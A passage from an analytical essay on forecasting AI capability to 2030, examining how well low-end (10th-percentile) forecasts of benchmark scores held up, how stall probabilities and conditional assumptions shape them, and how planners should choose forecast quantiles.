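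| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
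| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly what calibrated forecasters would achieve. (The OSWorld score was later revised from 66.3% to 72.6%, which may change the percentage for that benchmark.) These intervals were far better calibrated than those in most psychological experiments or those Carlini collected from his readers. But the sample is only five outcomes from a single year, on benchmarks whose scores are correlated, and only about a third of respondents gave valid intervals.

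Most people's lower limits can hold even when the median forecast is clearly wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was 7 points too high, but the result fell outside only 19 of 146 forecasters' intervals (13%). The figures don't separate results below the lower limit from results above the upper limit, but even if all 19 misses were below the lower limit, the other 87% of forecasters had lower limits that held.

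Flaws in the benchmark may also have contributed to the overestimate. OpenAI's later audit found flawed tests in at least 82 of the 500 problems. A system that solved all the remaining problems would score only about 84%, unless it also passed some flawed tests because it had seen the answers in training. Epoch AI had found that 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of the models it ran. Many forecasters expected scores close to 90%, where they thought the benchmark would saturate, so an unexpectedly low practical maximum could explain much of the overestimate.

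The question about public concern over technology is a better example of low-end forecasts that may have been too high. The result was less than a third of the median forecast, and 27% of respondents' intervals didn't contain it. Because the median was so much too high, the result probably fell below most of those intervals. If so, roughly a quarter of respondents set their 10th percentile above the result. The question wasn't about capability, but it shows that people who expected rapid AI progress could also set a low estimate too high.

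The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect because two errors cancelled. While people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median was about 30% too low among forecasts made before the announcement and about 10% too high among those made after it. Epoch AI's analyst was even more optimistic, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

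The announcement also gave forecasters a misleading minimum. OpenAI reported the 25% from its own test, but the survey's organisers used Epoch AI's results to settle the question, and Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. A forecaster who set her low limit at 25%, assuming the record could not be lower, would have been wrong if progress had stopped there.

### LEAP's FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts

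The FrontierMath forecasts in LEAP cover a longer period, and LEAP's experts also gave their own 25th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues report the figures below for FrontierMath's first three tiers.

| Date | Median of experts' 25th percentiles | Median of experts' medians | Median of experts' 75th percentiles | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 23.3% | 31% | 41.3% | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 38.0% | 55% | 70.0% | 94% by September 2026 |
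| End of 2030 | 51.6% | 75% | 93.0% | 94% by September 2026 |

The 94% figure comes from Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. By his account, the record passed the typical expert's 75th percentile for 2030 more than four years early. The lowest quarter of experts had medians of 60% or less for 2030, and forecasts from the middle of the panel were also much too low.

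None of the typical low estimates failed, though. The result at the end of 2025 was 17 points above the median expert's 25th percentile and just below her 75th. Three-quarters of the experts had medians of 37.5% or less for 2025, and a person's 25th percentile can't be higher than her median, so at least three-quarters of the 25th percentiles held. For 2030, three-quarters of the experts had medians of 90% or less, so at least that share of the 25th percentiles will hold if the 94% stands.

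The official result may differ from 94% because LEAP's rules seem to require testing on the uncorrected problems. Suppose every problem that Epoch AI later corrected, 42% of the total, was impossible to answer in its old form. A system that solved 94% of the rest would score about 55%. Even in this extreme case, the score would be above the median expert's 25th percentile of 51.6%, though below her median of 75%. Whether experts underestimated progress therefore depends partly on which set of problems the institute uses.

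LiveCodeBench Pro is harder to interpret because its problems change every quarter. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard problems in the third-quarter 2025 set, which already matched the median expert's forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post that this set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each of the previous four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

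Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight correct answers on a set of 15, but doesn't say which problem set it comes from. Because the sets differ in difficulty, the rise from 33% to 53% can't be read as a gain of 20 points on one scale. A score near 33% on 15 problems also has a standard error of about 12 points from luck alone. The question counts the highest score on any set, so one easy or lucky quarter can raise the record permanently. The institute therefore says that the final result will be at least 33%, even if later systems do worse on harder sets.

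The institute's summary gives no individual 25th percentiles for this question, but the medians are enough to check some of the 10th percentiles. Half of the experts had medians of 33% or less for 2030, so their 10th percentiles can't be higher than that, and the record has already reached that level. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters had medians of at least 60%, so some of their 10th percentiles may still be above the record and therefore unresolved.

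### Raising low estimates after fast progress

Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated 10th-percentile forecast about nine times in ten. Forecasters have often underestimated AI benchmark results, but a median that is too low doesn't prove that the 10th percentile is too low. People also make their ranges too narrow, which raises the 10th percentile and counteracts the effect of a low median.

A forecaster's 10th percentile can be right even when the rest of her forecast is inaccurate. Suppose the best possible forecast of a benchmark score is a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and she gives a normal distribution with a median of 63.6 and a standard deviation of 5. Both forecasts have a 10th percentile of 57.2 (70 − 1.28 × 10 and 63.6 − 1.28 × 5). Her 90th percentile is 70, so half of all outcomes will exceed it. Her record would look terrible, but raising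 her 10th percentile would make that percentile less accurate.

Not all real forecasters make this combination of errors. The LEAP experts' ranges for FrontierMath in 2030 were wide, with the middle half running from about 52% to 93%, so narrow ranges probably didn't offset their low medians. The record score has also risen, and if the 94% stands, a 10th percentile of 50% for FrontierMath in 2030 would now be too low. When a measure has a higher record and good evidence of faster growth, a forecaster should raise her low estimate by changing the assumptions that turned out wrong.

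Todd identified two errors in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when the better comparison was another doubling, from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. These corrections raise the forecast for the case where growth continues, but they give no reason to change the probability of a stall.

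Whether evidence of faster growth raises a forecaster's 10th percentile depends on how likely she thinks a stall is. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 20, and she expects 60 with a standard deviation of 15 if there is no stall. If she sees a 6% chance that the record stays at 20, her 10th percentile is about 34. Evidence that raises her no-stall forecast by 10 points then raises her 10th percentile to about 44. If she instead thinks the chance of a stall is 12%, her 10th percentile is 20 both before and after she sees the evidence.

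Raising every low estimate as a general rule also has a poor record, though a short one. Metaculus's 25th percentile for MATH was too high a year after the large underestimate of 2022, although it would not have been under a different eligibility rule. Forecasts for FrontierMath made after o3 were also too high. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was too fast. By Todd's summary, events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, so someone who used it as a central forecast had no reason to raise their estimates.

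### Fast years and the chance of a stall

A record from years of fast growth contains some information about the chance of a stall, but can't measure it precisely. As an illustration, if a lasting stall is equally likely to begin in any year, a 10% chance over four years is about 2.6% a year, and a 30% chance is about 8.5% a year. The probability of five years without a stall is then 88% at the lower rate and 64% at the higher one. After five years without a stall, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should put 58% on the lower one, which reduces her estimate of the chance of a stall over the next four years from 20% to about 18%.

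Even this small change assumes that past and future risks are the same. A financial crisis or a lasting legal halt could become more likely as AI grows, and there would be little sign of that in data from 2021 to 2026.

The record is more useful for testing specific arguments. In 2025, some LEAP panelists with low FrontierMath forecasts wrote that the fastest progress was over and that scores were approaching the flat part of an S-curve. Later scores refuted that argument for this benchmark. Forecasters who based their probability of a stall on it should lower that probability, but the scores are much weaker evidence about whether financing problems will cause a stall.

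Years of fast progress also distort the ranking of forecasters. In the earlier example with low estimates of 40 and 60, if the benchmark score is 94 in each of five yearly contests, the forecaster who always says 60 leads by 10 points. She leads even if the true chance of a score of 30 was 15% each year, which would make 40 the better forecast. A score of 30 in a sixth contest would put her 8 points behind. An organiser who gives extra weight to the best scorers from 2021 to 2026 will therefore tend to favour people who ignore stalls, and may raise the panel's 10th percentile without good reason.

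To find out who judges the chance of slow progress well, the organiser could ask forecasters for the probabilities of events that would make a stall more likely and can be checked within a year or two. Examples are the largest AI companies cutting their total spending on data centres in 2027, or METR's record going twelve months without rising. If such events happen about as often as the forecasters predict, their stall probabilities deserve more trust. These events are also rare, so the organiser would need to ask about many of them, preferably including some from other technologies. The tournament's climate questions suggest that some of the people who expected too little progress in AI would do badly on questions about other technologies because they would expect too much.

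## Reading published forecasts for 2030 and using them in decisions

Few published forecasts of AI capability in 2030 include a 10th percentile. Most give a median date, the chance of reaching one milestone, or a set of scenarios. Readers can still work out limits on the forecaster's 10th percentile, and sometimes a rough value, if they keep track of the forecaster's assumptions.

### From published numbers to a low estimate

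Forecasts that give probabilities for a series of intervals are the easiest to convert to a 10th percentile. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) is a play-money prediction market on the longest 50% time horizon of any model released by the end of August 2026. By February 2026, traders gave a 4% chance to less than 6 hours and an 8% chance to 6 to 8 hours. The cumulative probability reaches 10% three-quarters of the way through the second interval, or about 7.4 hours on a logarithmic scale. In October 2025, traders had put 16% on less than 6 hours, so their 10th percentile was then between 2 hours and 17 minutes, the record the market listed, and 6 hours. METR's later result of at least 16 hours was above both 10th percentiles.

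A median date only loosely constrains the 10th percentile. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. If "by 2030" includes the whole of that year, this expert's median for the 80% horizon at the end of 2030 is 8 hours, and the 10th percentile lies somewhere between the record of 3 hours and 6 minutes and that median.

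The public's median date was 2037, so the typical member of the public puts the chance of eight hours by the end of 2030 below 50%. The same two limits therefore apply. The superforecasters' median date was 2028, which sets no upper limit on their 10th percentile for 2030.

To narrow these ranges, the reader has to make an assumption about how uncertain the forecasters were. The institute's summary gives only medians for this question, but it gives quartiles for the experts' AGI dates. Counting from 2026, their median wait for AGI is 24 years and their 75th percentile is 39 years, or 1.6 times as long. If the waits are lognormally distributed, the 90th percentile is 1.9 times as far from the median as the 75th on a log scale, so the 90th-percentile wait is about 2.5 times the median.

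Suppose the same spread applies to eight-hour tasks, and the horizon grows at a steady but unknown rate. The median expert expects the horizon to grow from 3.1 to 8 hours by the end of 2030, which is 1.37 doublings. If growth is 2.5 times slower, the horizon doubles only 0.55 times by then and reaches about 4.5 hours.

| Group | Median date for eight hours | Limits on the 10th percentile for 2030 | Rough estimate |
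|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | At least 3.1 hours | 6 hours |
| Experts | 2030 | 3.1 to 8 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3.1 to 8 hours | 3.6 hours |

The last column depends on a spread taken from a question about a much more distant event. If the 90th-percentile wait were only 1.5 times the median, the experts' figure would be 5.8 hours. The estimates also treat each group's median as one person's belief, but the typical expert's 10th percentile could differ from what the group's median suggests.

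A larger problem is that the experts' median date for an 8-hour record, the end of 2030, looks too late given their own forecast for 2026. They expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every 7 months. To reach 8 hours only at the end of 2030, it would then have to slow to doubling every 39 months. The two medians may come from different people, but such an abrupt slowdown suggests that panelists thought about the date question differently. Most had probably also answered before METR added the Mythos result. At METR's pace since 2019, the record would reach 8 hours around February 2027. The 4.5 hours is therefore an estimate of what the panel believed in spring 2026, and a forecaster should not adopt it as her own forecast.

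### Forecasts that assume a condition

The survey's AGI dates are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Under that condition, the median expert gave AGI a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 40% and 60%. A 50% unconditional chance requires a 62.5% conditional chance, which is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, so the unconditional median is around 2057.

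The median expert gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, so there is no date this century by which she is 90% sure of it. She gives a 20% chance by 2039, so her chance by the end of 2030 can't be higher than that. Her 10th-percentile capability for 2030 is therefore below AGI, but the answers don't show how far below.

The exact definition matters too. The main text of the institute's summary sets the standard at the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote refers to "top human performance", which is harder to beat. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the institute's post on an earlier survey left out nuance that was in the full report. Its advice to read the full report is sound, although it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in how their prospects against AI are described.

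The AI Futures Project uses a different condition: its probabilities assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Halstead gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His model gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he lowered because they seemed overconfident. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had previously been unclear about its assumption. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none.

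The assumption removes deliberate slowdowns from the lower tail. Let w be the chance of a deliberate slowdown, and suppose that every outcome with such a slowdown falls below the conditional 10th percentile. The total chance of falling below that level is then

w + 0.10 × (1 − w)

If w is 15%, a value invented for illustration, this is 23.5%. The level that is 90% safe under the conditional forecast is then only 76.5% safe. If some slowdowns came too late to matter, the true figure would be between 76.5% and 90%.

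The reader can also test the low end of such a forecast by changing its inputs. The August post includes a simple model of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder arrives in May 2028. With the other inputs unchanged, it arrives after 2030 only if the doubling time is longer than about 12 months.

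But Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study of programmers. From there, the uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings. A doubling time of just over 6 months would then be enough to miss 2030. Two modest errors in the same direction can have the same effect as one large error, so changing one input at a time makes the low end look too high.

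The project's newest forecast is much more aggressive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they apply less the more the industry heeds the same post's call to pause or slow down.

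### The low ends side by side

None of the forecasts below states a 10th percentile for 2030.

| Source | What it implies about the low end for 2030 | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, eight-hour tasks | An 80% horizon between 3.1 and 8 hours | Results since May 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters, eight-hour tasks | An 80% horizon of at least 3.1 hours | Any upper limit, and results since May 2026 |
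| LEAP experts, AGI | Below AGI | How far below |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Below an automated coder, with roughly a 36% chance that none exists | Deliberate slowdowns |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher is likely well before 2030 | Deliberate slowdowns, and the date by which the team is 90% sure |
| Metaculus, household robots, 2025 | Below a reliable general household robot, which forecasters expected in 2032 | Everything except robots |
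| UK government, "Slow Burn" | AI well beyond that of 2026 | Any probability, and a stall |

Some of the forecasts in these rows differ but are compatible. A forecaster could believe both that household robots will disappoint and that an automated coder will arrive in 2028. She could also accept the November forecast and still give a lasting legal halt a 12% chance, which would put her 10th percentile close to today's record.

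Timing explains another part of the difference between the forecasts. LEAP's panelists answered in spring, while the November forecast came after METR's investigation at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's timelines shortened considerably in that time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, Lifland had moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

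Forecasters still disagree about what benchmarks mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still expect human-level AI decades apart, because one of them doubts that the benchmarks track it. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that such AI is decades away. The two might agree on a low estimate of METR's time horizon, but probably not on a low estimate of what AI can do in an office.

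### Which quantile a decision needs

A plan that fails if AI falls short needs a forecast from the lower tail, and a safeguard that fails if AI exceeds expectations needs one from the upper tail. How far into the tail depends on costs. Suppose a planner relies on AI reaching some level q. Each unit of capability that she could have used but didn't costs her u, and each unit by which AI falls short costs her s. Raising q slightly saves u if the outcome is above q and costs s if it is below. She should stop where the two balance:

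s × F(q) = u × (1 − F(q)), so F(q) = u / (u + s)

The 10th percentile is the right planning level when a shortfall is nine times as bad as an equal amount of unused capability. If it is three times as bad, the 25th percentile is better. Pinball loss weights errors in the same ratios, so it is a sensible way to score forecasts for such a planner.

In an invented example, a health service must decide in 2027 how many clerks to train for 2031. If it leaves a post unfilled and AI can't do the work, a temporary worker costs an extra $90,000. If it trains a clerk it doesn't need, retraining her costs $10,000. Its forecaster thinks AI will cover 400 posts at the median and 120 at the 10th percentile. If the service plans for 400 and AI covers only 120, it pays an extra $25.2 million for 280 temporary workers. If it plans for 120 and AI covers 400, it pays $2.8 million to retrain 280 clerks. With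 these costs, the service should leave 120 posts unfilled. It needs a forecast in posts, though, and it can't convert any published time horizon into posts without trials on its own work.

The same health service also has to protect its network against AI attacks, and here underestimating AI capability is the worse error. In the mixture example, the 10th percentile for the 50% horizon was 256 hours and the 90th was 262,144 hours. A defence that holds only against AI with a horizon shorter than 256 hours would have a 90% chance of facing AI at or above that limit by the end of 2030. If a successful attack cost 99 times as much as unneeded protection, even the 90th percentile would be too low, and the formula would give the 99th.

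Nobody can test a defence against AI that does 131 years of work in one task, so the service can buy protection for a year or two at a time, agree on a capability record that would trigger an early upgrade, and keep offline backups, which help against both strong and weak attackers. Using the median forecast for both staffing and security would leave the service with too few clerks if AI turned out weaker than the median, and too little protection if it turned out stronger.

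In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi makes the same point about larger plans. He thinks it would be a mistake either to rely on superintelligence not arriving in 2027 or to have no fallback if it takes longer. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

### How the UK government tests policies

The Government Office for Science wrote the UK government's 2030 scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the science department, and it wants policymakers to test each policy against several scenarios. It combined six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and security, into five scenarios. It left out any new action by the UK government so that officials can add their own policy and see how it performs. It encourages policy teams to ask, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" Teams can use the answers to find where a policy needs changing,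 what contingency plans it lacks and which early signs to watch for. Departments across government used an earlier set, drafted in 2023, in the same way.

The office assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios, so they can't replace a 10th-percentile forecast. Such a forecast might also be lower than any of them. Even a score of 1 on the office's five-point capability scale means systems substantially more capable than today's, and in the slow scenarios progress slows only after 2028. A team that sees more than a 10% chance of a stall would need to write its own scenario for it.

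Two of the scenarios have the same low capability but otherwise differ greatly. In "Slow Burn", organisations restrict what AI may do, defences generally keep pace with attackers, and few people lose their jobs. In "Open Frontier", freely available models nearly match the best closed ones, AI displaces a considerable number of workers, and malicious use is widespread. A team that tested a safeguard only against "Slow Burn" might conclude that it could relax the safeguard if capability turned out to be low, which would be unsafe if malicious use were as widespread as in "Open Frontier".

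### Combining several low estimates

Plans often depend on more than one capability. The clerical plan might need AI to complete long tasks, transcribe speech, use medical software, read old records and run at an acceptable price. If the planner sets each requirement at its 10th percentile, each has a 90% chance of being met. If the five are independent, the chance of meeting all of them is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

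The five requirements aren't independent, since a stall would hurt most of them at once. If there is a 6% chance of a stall in which all five fail, each requirement must have a 4.3% chance of failing without a stall to keep its total at 10%. The probability that all five succeed is then 0.94 × 0.957⁵, or about 76%. Whatever the correlation, this probability is between 50%, if no two failures ever coincide, and 90%, if they always do.

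A planner who wants a 90% chance that all five of a plan's requirements will be met can use the 2nd percentile for each one, because five 2% risks of falling short add up to at most 10%. This is cautious, and few people can judge a 2nd percentile well, so it is usually better to ask forecasters directly for the chance that all five will be met.

Correlation also makes backup plans less reliable. If any one of five approaches would be enough, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. But if a stall would make all five fail together, the 6% chance of a stall raises that to at least 6%.

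### From a benchmark to ordinary work

An AI system with an 80% horizon of eight hours fails one in five tasks of that length. If a job consists of five such tasks in a row, nobody checks the work between them, and failures are independent, the system completes the whole job about 33% of the time. An employer who needs 99% reliability can't infer from an 80% horizon which tasks the system can do that reliably.

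The kind of task matters as much as its length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are around 20 times longer on a class of software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would thus correspond to about 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and 4 to 6 hours on the randomly selected ones. The author had expected horizons on the easily checked tasks to be only about four times longer than on METR's, so even specialists can misjudge these conversions badly.

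Adoption and economic effects are further removed from benchmark results. The UK office warns that METR's data don't measure messier work or determine how fast organisations will adopt AI. In "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all code by 2030 but adds very little to economic growth, because employers give it limited access and autonomy. A finance ministry that inferred high tax revenue from a high benchmark forecast could therefore be badly wrong even if that forecast came true. It would need a separate 10th-percentile forecast for growth or revenue.

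### Updating as 2030 approaches

Forecasters need to revise a low estimate even when no new record is set. Suppose a forecaster sets her 10th percentile by assuming that the 80% horizon doubles every 14 months from the May 2026 record of 3.1 hours. That gives four doublings by the end of 2030, or about 50 hours. If the record is still 3.1 hours at the end of 2028, there is time for only 1.7 doublings at the same rate, which gives about 10 hours.

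She should also reconsider the chance of a stall. Say she began with 6%, and thinks that a year without a new record has a 90% chance if there is a stall and a 10% chance otherwise. After such a year, her probability of a stall should be

(0.06 × 0.90) / (0.06 × 0.90 + 0.94 × 0.10) ≈ 36%

This is far above 10%, so her 10th percentile drops to the floor. Before making such a large change, she should check that testers ran the newest systems, because there would also be no records that year if testing had stopped.

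A forecaster's 10th-percentile estimate for 2030 will usually rise as 2030 approaches, because the final result should be above it nine times in ten and the range of possible results narrows. A steady rise therefore doesn't prove that the first estimate was too low. The probability of reaching a fixed level, such as 16 hours, is a better check. If that probability keeps moving in the same direction for years, the forecaster has probably been reacting too slowly to new evidence.

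It helps to decide in advance which results would matter. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight specialists and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that growth in effective compute would triple its pace, given hypothetical test results. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the specialists' median probability would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. If AI beat people on the day-long tasks of the benchmark RE-Bench, their forecasts would hardly change, because many already expected that by 2027. Eighteen people are too few for precise figures, but their answers help show which impressive results would also be informative.

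The same evidence can affect the low and high ends of a forecast differently. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) notes that a year of steady progress gave more reason to trust METR's trend, which could raise the chance of fully automated AI research by 2033. But that year also ruled out the unusually fast progress that the author had thought plausible for 2025, and he judged that this mattered more. The first effect is the relevant one for a low estimate.

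Forecasters should also count each piece of evidence only once. METR's November investigation at Anthropic influenced the AI Futures Project's new forecast more than anything else did, and many other people revised their views because of it. A reader who updates on the investigation and again on each of these reactions counts the same evidence several times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check much of it. METR's central estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Zvi gives its range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Someone making a low estimate should give the bottom of that range serious weight.

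News of faster AI progress can lower the 10th percentile of a 2030 forecast while raising the median. Faster progress raises the capability expected if growth continues, but alarm about it may also make governments more likely to impose a lasting halt. If the total chance of a halt or other stall rises above 10% as a result, the 10th percentile falls to the current record.

The planner should compare each new record with both the forecast and the level her plan needs. If the health service needs an 80% horizon of six hours and METR records one of seven hours in 2027, the 10th-percentile forecast for that horizon no longer matters to the plan. The remaining risks are that the system will be too expensive, will prove unreliable in the service's own trials, or will no longer be sold in 2030.
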